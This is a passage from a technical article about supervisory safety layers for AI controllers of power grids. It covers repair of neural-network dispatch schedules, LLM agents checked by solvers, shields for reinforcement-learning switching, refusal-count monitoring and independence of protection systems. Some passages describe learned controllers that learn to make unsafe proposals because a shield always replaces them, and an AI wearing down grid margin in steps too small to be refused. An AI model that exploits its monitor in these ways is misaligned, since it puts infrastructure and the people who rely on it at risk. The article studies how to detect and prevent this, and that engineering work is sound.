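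A slightly more expensive schedule 15 minutes earlier would have prevented the shortage. The previous schedule, 150 and 30 MW, met every limit. If the plants had run at 130 and 50 MW, G2 could have reached 100 MW in time. That would have cost $600 an hour more, or $150 for the interval. A layer that checks one interval at a time cannot detect a coming shortage, so it should also test each proposal against the demand forecast for the next few intervals.

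A solver that stops without an answer hasn't shown that a case is infeasible. *Not All Warm Starts Help* (Taheri and Molzahn, 2026) describes a test on 19 grids in which a widely used AC solver could not finish on a grid of 8,387 buses from its standard starting data. The solver ran out of iterations, as it did in every other failure in the study, and never reported that no schedule existed. The layer should refuse the proposal whether the solver stalls or the case is infeasible, but a stalled solver calls for another starting point or the DC model, while a real shortage calls for a battery or load shedding.

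### Getting compliant schedules from a neural network

A neural dispatcher is a network that computes a schedule from demand in milliseconds. It learns to do this either from thousands of solved cases or from the underlying equations. A trained network respects the operating limits most of the time, but *GENCO* (2026), which presents one such network, describes feasibility in some of these designs as "encouraged rather than guaranteed".

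The percentage of individual limits satisfied is, by itself, a poor measure of safety on a large grid. Before any repair, the schedules from Park and colleagues' network satisfied 99.7% of individual limits, averaged over seven grids, but only 27% of the schedules satisfied every limit, and on four of the grids none did. On a grid with 17,000 limits, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean about 50 violations per schedule.

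**Projection** replaces the neural network's schedule with the nearest compliant one, as in the two-plant example. With the DC model, finding that schedule means solving another quadratic program. With the AC model, it can be slow, and *Unsupervised Learning for AC Optimal Power Flow with Fast Physics-Aware Layer* (2026) warns of "significant computational overhead". *A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF* (2026) nevertheless builds a search for the closest feasible schedule into the neural network, and the resulting schedules met every constraint in tests on grids of 118 and 9,241 buses.

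*Real-Time Neural Distributed Energy Resources Dispatch with Feasibility Guarantees* (2026) describes a variant that takes less computation but needs one schedule that is known to be safe. Finding that schedule is the hard part. The method draws a straight line from it to the neural network's schedule and tests the midpoint. If the midpoint complies, the search continues in the half nearer the neural network's schedule, and otherwise in the half nearer the safe one. Twenty halvings locate the edge of the compliant range to within a millionth of the line's length. The result always complies because the method only returns a point that has passed the test, but it may be some way from the compliant schedule nearest to the neural network's.

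**Completion** reduces the number of variables the network has to predict. *DC3* (Donti, Rolnick and Kolter, 2021) uses the balance equations to calculate the rest. In the two-plant example, the network needs to predict only $P_1$, because $P_2$ has to be $250 - P_1$. On a real grid, a power-flow calculation supplies the remaining variables, so supply and demand always balance. DC3 then corrects violations of the other limits with a few small steps in the direction that reduces the violations fastest. Training includes the same steps, so the network learns to make predictions that the steps can correct.

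In tests on a 57-bus grid, 97 of DC3's 100 schedules cost an average of 0.22% more than the solver's. The other three cost less than the optimum, which was possible only because they slightly broke a limit. DC3 was about ten times as fast as the solver when DC3 ran on a graphics processor and the solver ran on a CPU. When both ran on a CPU, DC3 took 0.91 seconds and the solver took 0.95.

**Repair layers** work on a finished network, whatever its design. Afrin and Ardakanian's layer runs a power flow on the proposed schedule and adds up the violations into a score $\psi$. It then calculates how each control $u$ would change the score, and takes the shortest step that would bring it to zero if the effects were linear:

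$$\Delta u = -\frac{\psi}{\lVert\nabla\psi\rVert^2}\,\nabla\psi.$$

If an overload of 70 MW falls by 1 MW for every megawatt taken off G1, one step moves G1 from 220 MW to 150 MW. The real layer first rescales the controls, because some are in megawatts and others are voltages. It also repeats the cycle up to 40 times, because real grids are not linear.

Afrin and Ardakanian trained three kinds of neural network on demand within 10% of normal, then tested them on unseen conditions. Under extreme weather and light load, two of the three produced no compliant schedule in 2,000 attempts. The repair layer fixed every schedule from all three. This is a striking result for a simple method, but the grid had only 14 buses, and the researchers offer no guarantee that the search will succeed. The layer also checks only the intact grid, so it would have passed the 220 and 30 MW proposal unchanged.

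Park and colleagues combine completion with repair on much larger grids. Their repair step follows engineering rules, such as relieving an overloaded line by shifting output between plants according to how strongly each plant affects that line. It keeps a change only if the total violation falls enough, and otherwise tries a change half as large. The share of fully compliant schedules rose from 27% to 99.6%.

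Unlike a full solver, this kind of repair layer depends on the quality of the AI's proposed schedule. On one 2,312-bus grid, the same repair fixed 97% of the schedules from Park and colleagues' network but only 20% of those from an earlier network, CANOS, even though CANOS had satisfied 98% of the individual limits.

The repaired schedules complied less often on real operating data than in the standard test. In the standard test, which varied demand by up to 10%, every repaired schedule for the Korean grid complied. Park and colleagues then used 116 hourly snapshots of the real grid over five days, with plants and lines going in and out of service. They briefly retrained the neural network before each snapshot, and 83% of the repaired schedules complied. The remaining violations were mostly voltages at the ends of weakly connected lines, which the repair could not correct because it is not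 allowed to adjust transformers.

They also tested the network on grids that had just lost a line or a plant. On the two largest of the four grids, every repaired schedule complied. On a 118-bus grid that had lost a plant, only 70% complied. That figure was the same for all three networks they tried, which suggests that the repair and the grid were the obstacle. These tests show that the method can find a new schedule after a failure. The study did not test whether the method can meet the N-1 rule, which requires a single schedule that stays within limits through any failure.

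The most cautious way to use a neural dispatcher is as **a starting point for a solver**. An AC solver improves a first guess step by step, so a good guess should save time, and the solver still produces the final schedule however bad the guess was. The savings have been hard to achieve. Suri, Hilmarsson and Bose (2026), in *WARP*, gave a solver the exact optimal schedule for a 118-bus grid as its first guess. The solver needed 23.7 iterations on average, compared with 22.6 from its default start.

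This happens because these solvers start well inside the limits and approach them gradually, whereas the cheapest schedule usually sits on several limits, which is the worst place for them to begin. They also keep a multiplier for each limit, which is the amount the cost would fall if the limit were one unit looser. In the two-plant example, the multiplier on the circuit limit is $30 an hour per megawatt. When Suri and colleagues' network predicted the multipliers and the solver's other internal values along with the schedule, the average fell to 5.4 iterations.

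Taheri and Molzahn found similar results on grids of up to 30,000 buses. A complete and exact set of starting values cut the median solving time by 48%, but 12 of the 14 incomplete sets that included multipliers increased it. Starting from a DC solution gave no significant speedup once they counted the time to compute that solution.

Yang and colleagues report a better result with a partial guess. Their network made a solver 1.66 times as fast on average over 54 grids. The two findings may be compatible, because the network slowed the solver on 13 of the grids, all with fewer than 800 buses, and Suri and colleagues tested only a small grid.

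| Method | Test grids | Schedules meeting every limit | Extra cost | Time (conventional solver) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion, Donti and colleagues | 57 buses | 97% | 0.2% | 0.09 s (0.95 s) |
| Repair, Afrin and Ardakanian | 14 buses | 21–99% before, 100% after | 1–10% over the best of five solver runs | 0.06–0.07 s (0.22 s) |
| Completion and repair, Park and colleagues | 57 to 4,601 buses | 27% before, 99.6% after | 1.2% | 0.11 s (0.6–11 s) on the three largest grids |
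| The same, on real Korean snapshots | 4,492 buses | 83% after | 2.5% | Up to 100 s of preparation first |
| Starting point, Yang and colleagues | 500 to 3,889 buses | Left to the solver | None | 1.66 times as fast as the solver alone |

Yang and colleagues' network also predicts whether a compliant schedule exists at all, with 95% accuracy on grids like those in its training. But on an unfamiliar grid of 6,470 buses, it classified all 750 test cases as infeasible, although 355 had a solution. Training on 1,000 examples from that grid largely corrected this. The prediction could help an operator decide which of many scenarios to study first, but approving a schedule should require a power-flow calculation.

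### Language-model agents

A language model can also propose dispatch actions, but it may correctly describe what a schedule should achieve and still get the arithmetic wrong. *VeraGrid-Agent* (Tripathi, Mohsenian-Rad and Raissi, 2026) tested seven models on 150 multiple-choice questions about an eight-bus network with solar panels, batteries and car chargers. Guessing among the four options would score 25%. The models scored 41% to 49% on their own, and 97% to 100% when they could write an input file for a dispatch solver, run the solver and read the results.

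In nearly all the remaining errors, the solver ran correctly but the model had misread the problem. For instance, it added up losses at only one end of a line, or confused the power a solar plant delivered with the power it had to hold back. Such errors matter more when a model is controlling a grid than when it is answering test questions. If an agent describes the two 150 MW circuits to its solver as a single 300 MW line, the solver will correctly return 220 and 30 MW as the cheapest schedule for that line. The supervisory layer must therefore run its own calculation on its own grid data rather than accept the agent's solver output as evidence.

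In *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026), an agent submits a structured answer, such as a dispatch schedule, and a fixed program recalculates the physics and lists every violation. The program ignores the agent's written explanation, so the agent gets no credit for arguing persuasively for an overloaded line. It treats a missing number, or text in place of a number, as an ordinary failure, and a supervisory layer should too. The strongest agents scored close to the maximum, although the tasks are small and none of the checks runs a full grid simulator. When every agent failed the same task, Trashchenkov looked for a fault in the task or the checker and found a bug that the checker's own tests had missed. An operator whose supervisory layer suddenly refuses everything should likewise check for a fault in the layer or in the task it was given.

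Dai and colleagues point out that instructions in a prompt are not enforceable constraints. An agent told to respect the N-1 rule will probably do so on most days, but the supervisory layer is needed for the days when it doesn't. Time is less of a problem, since Tripathi and colleagues' agents took about 20 seconds per question.

### Whether the layer makes the AI superfluous

In the two-plant example, the AI contributed nothing. The layer would have executed 150 MW and 100 MW for any G1 proposal above 150 MW, and a solver with the same limits would have found that schedule without the AI. The same objection applies to any layer that can find the nearest compliant schedule on a full AC model, because it already has the grid data, the limits and an optimisation program. An engineer only has to change its objective from "closest to the AI's proposal" to "cheapest" to run it without the AI.

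A supervisory layer doesn't need to solve the whole dispatch problem. Checking a schedule takes one power flow calculation for the intact grid and one for each possible loss, whereas finding the best schedule means searching among all of them. A layer that only checks schedules, or also makes small repairs, can therefore be much simpler than a solver. But it will sometimes fail, as it did for one in six of the real Korean snapshots, and the operator then needs a fallback. Afrin and Ardakanian suggest a conventional solver, which the operator would still have to buy and maintain, so the AI would save only computing time.

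The usual argument for neural dispatch is speed. *Two collaborative efforts with Microsoft Research* (2026), a page by a *GridSFM* co-author, reports that the network is roughly 1,000 times as fast as a full AC solver, but that figure covers only the raw prediction. Including the power flow and repairs, Park and colleagues needed 0.11 seconds for the Korean grid, compared with 0.59 seconds for the fastest conventional solver they tried. This difference is irrelevant when the grid needs one schedule every five minutes. They also retrained their model before each snapshot using 20 conventionally solved examples, which took about 40 seconds to produce, so a solver could have produced the schedule itself in a few seconds.

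Speed begins to matter when the operator wants to examine many possible futures. At those rates, a thousand scenarios for wind, sun and demand would take the solver about ten minutes and the neural method less than two, so only the neural method would fit into a five-minute interval. However, six computers running the solver in parallel would be about as fast, and they would be easier to certify. The case for the neural method is stronger for a full AC schedule that also satisfies the N-1 rule, because the solver then has to handle thousands of versions of the grid at once. A fast, roughly right proposal could save the most time there, but none of these studies tested this case.

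The better argument for using the AI is that it might account for uncertainty in demand. Before demand rose in the example, a schedule of 150 and 30 MW and one of 130 and 50 MW both met every limit, so the layer would have accepted either. A solver that looked at only one interval would have chosen the first because it was cheaper. The second costs $150 more but avoids a possible shortage. If the shortage would cost customers $50,000, the extra $150 is worth spending whenever the chance of such a jump in demand is above 0.3%. An AI trained on years of weather and demand data might estimate that chance well, whereas the layer only checks limits and does not forecast demand. The layer would still be necessary because the AI will sometimes be wrong.

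Conventional methods can also plan for several scenarios at once, but the problem grows with each scenario added. A learned controller could in principle help here, but there is no evidence of this so far, because the neural dispatchers described here all learned to schedule for demand that was already known, which solvers already do well. An operator who needs one schedule every five minutes for a grid of a few thousand buses should, for now, use the solver.

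## Screening switching actions on a transmission grid

Operators can relieve an overloaded line by opening or closing circuit breakers, which reroutes power without changing any plant's output. Switching costs almost nothing, whereas redispatch means paying one plant to produce less and another to produce more. The case for learned controllers is also stronger in switching than in dispatch, because conventional solvers struggle with the number of possible configurations, as van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) explain in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*.

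Suppose plant A produces 30 MW, plant B produces 120 MW, and a town uses all 150 MW. Three identical lines connect the three places in a triangle. In the DC model, two thirds of each plant's power takes the direct line to the town, and one third goes through the other plant's substation. The line from A to the town therefore carries 60 MW, with 20 MW from A and 40 MW from B. If its rating is 50 MW, it is overloaded by 20%. Shifting production from A to B barely helps, because the flow falls to 50 MW only when plant A shuts down. Opening the line between the plants removes the overload immediately. Each plant's power then takes only its direct line, so A's line carries 30 MW and B's carries 120 MW, which is acceptable if B's line is rated at 130 MW.

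### How a shield works

A safety filter can cut a power command from 1 megawatt to 0.5, but a transmission line is either open or closed, so the filter has to select from a list of separate switching actions. A grid with 20 lines has about a million combinations of open and closed lines, and one with 59 lines has more than $10^{17}$. Operators can also split a substation by moving some of its connections to a second busbar (the conductor that joins them), which changes the routes power can take. Van der Sar and colleagues put the number of single actions on one 36-substation test grid at about 65,000.

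A shield handles this by testing only what the AI proposes:

1. The AI controller proposes an action, such as opening one line.
2. The shield simulates the grid after that action and calculates each line's loading $\rho_\ell$, which is its flow divided by its rating.
3. If no loading exceeds the limit, the action goes through.
4. Otherwise the shield refuses it and substitutes another, such as the AI's next choice or doing nothing.

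This is the Simplex switching rule with a weaker test, which asks only whether the next state is within its limits. With $F(x,u)$ as that simulated state, a proposal passes if

$$\max_\ell \rho_\ell\big(F(x, u_{\text{prop}})\big) \leq \rho_{\max}.$$

Suppose the AI proposes opening A's overloaded line in the triangle. All 150 MW would then reach the town over B's line, loading it to 1.15, so the shield blocks the action. If the shield's fallback is to do nothing, A's line stays at 1.2 until protection disconnects it. B's line then carries the same 150 MW, so blocking the action only delays the blackout. A shield therefore has to simulate its fallback as well as the proposed action.

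*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The shield can either give the AI a list of safe actions before it chooses or replace unsafe choices afterward. In the second arrangement, the AI can submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the first safe one.

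They also compute the safe actions in advance. One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank whose valve must stay in position for at least three seconds after it moves. Water enters at up to 2 litres a second, possibly with no outflow. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. A shield that checked only the next second would allow the valve to open at 97 litres, and the tank could overflow before the valve was allowed to close.

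To find such limits, the algorithm treats the problem as a game against the environment. It starts with every state in a coarse model of the tank and removes those that break a rule. It then removes any state from which the environment could force the tank into a removed state, and repeats this step until there are no more to remove. The remaining states form the safe set, and the shield allows any action that is certain to stay within it. The tank's game has 602 states, and the shield took less than a second to compute. A 59-line grid has too many states for this method, even without counting variations in demand, so grid shields simulate forward from the present state instead.

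### Grid2Op and its competitions

Most research on switching uses Grid2Op, a free simulator from the French transmission operator RTE. In 2019, RTE launched a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) describes the first, which used a 14-substation grid. Later competitions used grids with 36 and 118 substations and added an opponent that disconnects lines.

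A step in Grid2Op represents five minutes. The AI can normally change one line and one substation per step, and must then wait before changing the same line or substation again. A line that stays overloaded too long disconnects and remains out for at least ten steps. The run ends when any load or generator loses its connection. The simulator handles voltage control and the balance of supply and demand itself, so good performance in Grid2Op is not evidence that a shield can handle hazards like the overvoltage in Spain.

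The competitions provide good evidence for checking actions by simulation. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reports that all of the top ten teams on both tracks of the 2020 contest simulated actions before executing them, and calls this a "must-have". But simulation was not enough to keep the grid running in every scenario. Each track had 24 week-long scenarios, and nine on one track and seven on the other remained unfinished. The winner scored 59 and 51 on a scale where doing nothing earns 0 and finishing a scenario earns 80. On one track, a program with no learning came second with 49 points by simulating actions from a fixed list of 200.

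Van der Sar and colleagues compared learning and simulation more directly. On the 14-substation grid, with runs of about 8,000 steps, they tested a program that simulates all 133 permitted actions whenever a line is close to its limit and picks the one with the lowest peak loading:

| | Runs completed, no attacks | Steps survived, no attacks | Steps survived, lines under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
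| Doing nothing | 0% | 21% | 2% |
| Learned controller | 79% | 87% | 5% |
| Simulating every action | 100% | 100% | 9% |

Nobody completed a run under attack. A controller trained with the attacks did slightly better than the one in the table, at 6%.

On a small grid, a simulator with no AI outperforms the learned controller. The simulator took 370 milliseconds per decision, compared with 2 for the learned controller. At that speed, simulating 65,000 actions would take three minutes, which still fits into a five-minute step, but simulating every pair of them would take more than two months. A learned controller is therefore best used to shorten the list of actions and to find sequences of them, and the shield then simulates the few that remain. Most of the leading teams in 2020 worked this way. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) adds a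 learned estimate of overload risk that screens actions before the simulation.

### A shielded controller under test

In April 2026, Gitesh Malik published a test of a full shielded design in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*. A learned policy proposes switching actions, and a shield simulates each action one step ahead and blocks it if it would overload a line. Malik trained the policy on the 14-substation grid, then tested it on that grid with a forced line outage and, without retraining, on a larger grid. Each run lasted at most 200 steps, or about 17 hours. Peak loading is the highest loading of any line during a run, averaged over the runs.

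| | Small grid after an outage: steps | Peak loading | Refusals per run | Larger grid: steps | Peak loading | Refusals per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy | 50 | 1.21 | – | 200 | 0.88 | – |
| Shield without hierarchy | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Hierarchy without shield | – | – | – | 200 | 0.98 | – |
| Hierarchy and shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

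Adding a shield tripled the plain policy's survival on the small grid, but it did not always keep loading within the limit of 1.0, which the paper calls a hard invariant. The shielded policy still reached 1.14, even though the shield refuses anything above 0.98. The shield guarantees only that it never executes a switching action that its simulation predicts will cause an overload in the next step.

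The limited action list may explain the overload. The paper's main text mentions reconnecting lines and adjusting generators, but its appendix lists only opening a single line or doing nothing. A shield that looks one step ahead can approve a series of openings, each harmless when it happens, until demand rises and the remaining lines can't carry it. The controller then has no way to reconnect a line. When the shield rejects an action, it substitutes doing nothing, even if that also leaves a line overloaded. A variant labelled "Random Safe", which apparently chose random actions and screened them with the shield, lasted only 102 steps on the small grid with no forced outages.

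The same list allows only disconnections, which makes it hard to credit the hierarchical controller with much skill. Van der Sar and colleagues found that their trained controllers almost never benefited from disconnecting a line, and used that option less than once in 200 runs without attacks. The best policy for Malik's controller may therefore be to do nothing most of the time, which would also explain why the shield refused so little. In van der Sar and colleagues' runs on the same small grid, doing nothing lasted about 1,700 steps on average without attacks, far beyond a 200-step cap, whereas Malik's plain policy lasted 164 steps in normal conditions. Under repeated attacks, doing nothing lasted only about 150 steps, so surviving the forced outage may have taken some skill. Malik reports no test of doing nothing, though one would settle the question.

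On the larger grid, the plain policy also survived all 200 steps, which contradicts the paper's statement that such policies failed on both grids. The shield without the hierarchy had a higher peak loading than the plain policy, 0.91 against 0.88. The paper describes this variant as a learned policy in one place and as random actions in another, so the comparison may not isolate the shield's effect. Adding the shield to the hierarchical controller lowered its peak from 0.98 to 0.87, about the same as the plain policy's. These averages seem to come from five runs each, with no measure of spread, so the 0.03 gap between the shield-only variant and the plain policy is weak evidence of a difference, and the 0.01 gap between the shielded hierarchical controller and the plain policy is no evidence of one.

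Malik also overstates the size of the larger grid, giving it 118 buses when Grid2Op's *Available environments* lists 36 substations and 59 lines. The word "large" in the grid's name refers to the amount of data. The paper also doesn't explain how a network trained to choose among 21 actions on a 20-line grid could choose among 60 on this one. Testing the claim that the design transfers to unfamiliar grids would require one of the true 118-substation grids, which have 186 lines, with week-long runs and a full set of actions. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark designed with major transmission operators, offers standard tasks for such comparisons.

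### How far ahead to look

In the triangle example, the controller has opened the line between the plants, leaving 30 MW on A's line and 120 MW on B's. Suppose demand will rise by 20 MW over the next 15 minutes, and plant B is scheduled to cover all of it. A one-step check approves the opening because both lines are within their ratings five minutes later. A three-step check finds that B's line will reach 140 MW, 10 MW above its rating. Closing the line between the plants again wouldn't help, because it would overload A's line, which would then carry 67 MW. Instead, the line should stay open and plant A should cover at least 10 of the extra 20 MW. The operator needs to know this early enough for plant A to ramp up.

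A multi-step shield therefore requires

$$\max_\ell \rho_\ell(x_{t+k}) \leq \rho_{\max} \quad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, H,$$

where the simulation starts with the proposed action and continues with a fallback plan. It needs a forecast of demand and generation for each step. Grid2Op's environments gave forecasts one step ahead until 2023, when a new one extended them to 12 steps, or an hour.

Searching for the best sequence of actions takes a lot of computation. With ten candidate actions at each five-minute step, there are $10^{12}$ possible sequences in an hour. A shield's task is much easier because it only has to show that one safe continuation exists, and checking a single hour-long plan takes 12 simulations. Repeating them for the loss of each of 59 lines, as the N-1 rule requires, would take about 700 simulations, or two seconds at the speed of the small-grid tests. Larger grids take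 longer to simulate, but a five-minute step leaves plenty of time. The competition rules don't require agents to satisfy the N-1 rule, so good scores there are little evidence that an agent does.

Some competitors have chosen actions by searching further ahead. AlphaZero-2022, which won the 2022 contest, explored a tree of future actions, and van der Sar and colleagues note that an earlier version of this method helped to identify critical situations early. Forecast errors make long look-ahead less reliable. A shield can approve an unsafe action if it relies on an hour-old estimate of wind power, but it will block almost every action if it allows for every possible error. Tightening the loading limit a little for each further step, as predictive filters do, is a reasonable compromise.

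### Training with or without the shield

A shield prevents accidents while a robot is training in the real world. Grid controllers train in simulators, where a blackout does no harm, so the choice between training with or without a shield depends on which produces a better controller.

Training with a shield often speeds up learning. In Alshiekh and colleagues' water-tank test, shielded programs found the best policy much sooner than unshielded ones. Training without a shield doesn't reliably teach caution. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an unshielded agent that earned a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), unshielded agents still reached unsafe states after training in all but one environment, while shielded agents never did. That result doesn't show that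 the shielded agents had learned to propose safe actions, because the shield was there to stop unsafe ones.

They may have learned the opposite, like the pendulum controllers that came to depend on a backup's corrections. Alshiekh and colleagues explain that if a refused proposal earns the reward of the action that replaced it, unsafe proposals can become part of the AI's best policy, because the shield always replaces them with something safe. Penalizing unsafe proposals teaches the AI to avoid them, but doesn't guarantee that it will. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) identifies a related problem in layers that correct continuous commands. Many different unsafe proposals lead to the same safe command and earn the same reward, so the AI can't learn which were nearly safe and which were disastrous. A penalty that grows with the predicted overload would let the AI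 learn the difference.

Van der Sar and colleagues measured this kind of dependence in grid controllers, using a helper rule instead of a shield. The rule returns substations to their standard layout whenever every line is below 90% of its rating. Controllers that trained and ran with the rule completed 88% of runs, and those that never had it completed 79%. Controllers that trained with the rule but ran without it completed only 34%.

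*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) notes that a shield may be discarded after training or kept as a monitor. On a grid it has to stay, because a controller penalised for unsafe proposals can still make them. It therefore makes sense to train the controller with the shield in place and penalise it whenever the shield refuses an action. The operator should also test the controller in simulation without the shield to see how much depends on the shield working.

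### What a rising refusal count means

Malik suggests that frequent refusals are a sign that a policy fits the grid's limits badly. The small-grid results support this, with 23.6 refusals per run for the worse controller and 0.25 for the better one. In service, the worse controller would have about 43 refusals a day and the better one about one every three days. An operator used to the lower rate would quickly notice a change.

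A rise can also have causes outside the AI. Maintenance may have taken a line out, or a cold week may have pushed demand up, so that actions that were harmless last month now cause overloads. The shield's own grid data may be out of date. To separate these causes, the shield can simulate doing nothing every time it refuses a proposal:

- If doing nothing would keep every line within its limit, the AI proposed to make a healthy grid unsafe. A run of such refusals is a reason to take the AI out of service until someone finds the cause.
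- If doing nothing would also break a limit, the grid is already in trouble and the shield may have no safe action to substitute. The operator needs an immediate alarm, because a refusal doesn't solve the problem.

In a second test, the operator runs the AI and the shield every week on a fixed set of saved grid states. If refusals rise in service but not on the saved states, the grid has moved into conditions the AI handles badly. If they rise on the saved states too, someone has changed the AI or the shield, perhaps by retraining the AI or updating the shield's limits.

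A low refusal count is weaker evidence than a high one. A controller that always does nothing gives the shield no switching actions to refuse, and a shield with the wrong line ratings may approve everything. The count also misses slow failures, because a one-step shield would have approved each of the line openings that gradually weakened the grid. The operator should therefore also watch the remaining margin, $1 - \max_\ell \rho_\ell$, and the number of open lines. If the margin shrinks for days while refusals stay at zero, the AI is using up the grid's spare capacity in steps too small for the shield to refuse.

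## Keeping the layer independent of the AI

A shield whose rating for a line is too high will approve an overload, but this does no harm until the AI proposes one. The AI probably will propose one if it reads its ratings from the same file. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables or misleads both the AI controller and the supervisory layer. The more independent the two are, the fewer faults can affect both.

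Suppose the gauge in the water tank sticks at 8 metres. The AI keeps filling because the tank appears to have room. The monitor reads the same gauge, finds the level below its switching point of 9.1 metres, and passes every command until the tank overflows, even though both the AI and the monitor are working as designed. If the monitor had its own gauge, the two readings should never differ by more than 0.2 metres, the most that gauge error allows. With the water rising by 0.2 metres a minute, the monitor would detect a larger difference by the time the level reached 8.5 metres, and could close the valve. But if both gauges measure through the same pipe and the pipe clogs, they will show the same wrong level.

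### How process plants separate protection from control

Chemical plants and refineries have long kept protection separate from control. *Functional safety*, a page by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes the basic process control system, which runs the plant day to day and which engineers design for flexibility and output. A safety instrumented system is a set of sensors, logic and valves that detects a dangerous condition and brings the plant to a safe state. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies it to process plants.

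Under IEC 61511, a plant normally keeps its control and protection systems separate. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) lists five reasons for this. Separation stops control faults from reaching the protection system, lets engineers change the control system freely, makes the protection system easier to assess, helps keep intruders out of it, and reduces the analysis needed to show that both systems are sound.

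The separation has weakened. Older plants typically used separate computers, often from different suppliers, with no data connection between them. Newer plants increasingly put both systems on one network, sometimes with a shared engineering workstation, and a few run both in the same controller. The 61508 Association accepts these designs but warns that the same people may build and maintain both systems. It recommends separate documents and test procedures, and preferably separate teams.

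IEC 61508 grades safety systems by how rarely they fail. A system at the lowest of its four levels may fail up to one time in ten when it has to act, and each higher level cuts that limit tenfold. These limits are for systems that have to act no more than about once a year. Shamseldein's checker refused 1% of ten proposals a second, or about 3 million a year. If it missed one in 10,000 of the commands it should refuse, about 300 would get through every year. A layer this busy therefore needs a limit on dangerous failures per hour. HSE gives one dangerous failure in a billion hours as the lowest rate anyone may claim.

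An operator can't avoid this requirement by arguing that the AI rarely makes mistakes. HSE lets operators assume, at best, one failure in 100,000 hours (about 11 years) for a control system that is not safety-related. An operator who relies on a lower rate to show that the risk is tolerable has to treat the control system as a safety system. If the layer runs on the ordinary control system, IEC 61511 also caps the total risk reduction from protection on that system at a factor of 100, according to Control Global's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates*.

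### What the standards add for AI

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report, so it gives guidance rather than requirements. It notes that established safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. It covers AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for designing one, and non-AI safety functions that protect equipment under AI control. Most supervisory layers belong to the last group, and one section covers functions that use constraints to keep a system within safe limits. The report warns that an AI that keeps learning in service gradually departs from the behaviour engineers tested. This is another reason to keep the AI out of the layer, whose safety argument depends on such tests.

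An unfinished successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set requirements for the same three uses, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. The comment period on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which gives examples, closed in April 2026.

IEC 61508 is also changing. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 1* sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I can meet the existing rules, and class II must also meet those of TS 22440. Class III is technology for which nobody has yet identified adequate methods, and the draft covers only the hardware it runs on. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition.

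### What to separate and how to check it

HSE extends independence well beyond the computer, to wiring routes, power, buildings, maintenance procedures and staff. Where two systems share any of these, the operator has to define how they remain independent. For a supervisory layer, the main items are:

| Item | What independence requires | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | The layer has its own measurement of each quantity it limits | Freeze one of the AI's readings; the layer must notice the disagreement |
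| Computing hardware | The layer has its own processor and memory | Overload the AI's computer; the layer must still finish every check on time |
| Power supply | The layer has its own feed and battery | Cut each supply in turn; the plant must go to its fallback |
| Network path | The AI's only route to the equipment runs through the layer | Disconnect the layer; no AI command may arrive |
| Software | The layer has its own code, plant model and data | List every file and library that both use, and work out what an error in each would do |
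| Development team | Different people build the AI and the layer | Find out who wrote the limits, who trained the AI and who approved each |
| Authority to change settings | Neither the AI nor its maintainers can edit the limits | Try it from the AI's account; the attempt must fail and leave a record |

Engineers should run the physical tests on a test system or with the plant stopped.

Duplicating every meter on a grid would be expensive. A cheaper check is to compare the existing meters' readings, because nearly all the power that enters a substation has to leave it. If a plant's meter reads 150 MW and the meters on its two circuits read 75 and 40 MW, at least one of the readings is wrong. Random faults rarely produce false readings that balance, though an intruder could choose some that do.

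The equipment that carries out the commands is harder to separate. If the tank's inlet valve jams open, neither the AI nor the backup can close it. The layer needs a second valve, or the tank needs an overflow pipe.

Separate teams provide less independence than one might expect. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification, then ran each program on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. A layer therefore benefits from using a different method from the AI's, as well as having different authors. It also needs its own source for the limits, because two teams that copy a line rating from the same document will both copy any error in it.

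### One faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

A layer with a sensor of its own can still cause an accident if that sensor fails. Boeing's 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air became too steep. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight. According to Indonesia's accident investigators, the sensor in use on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 another false reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died.

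MCAS was a simple function with no AI, but it could move the aircraft's controls by itself, much as a supervisory layer can replace a command. The US Federal Aviation Administration let the aircraft fly again only after Boeing changed the software. MCAS now compares the readings from both sensors and stops working if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It also acts only once for each steep-angle event, and can no longer overpower a pilot who pulls back on the control column.

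It is reasonable for MCAS to switch off when its sensors disagree, because pilots can fly without it. A supervisory layer that switched itself off would leave the AI unsupervised, so a sensor disagreement should also remove the AI from control. The fallback then has to be safe whichever sensor is right. Closing the tank's inlet valve is safe in either case for a while. With three sensors, the layer can keep operating on the middle reading, which stays within the range of the two good sensors even if the third is faulty.

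### The alarms that failed in August 2003

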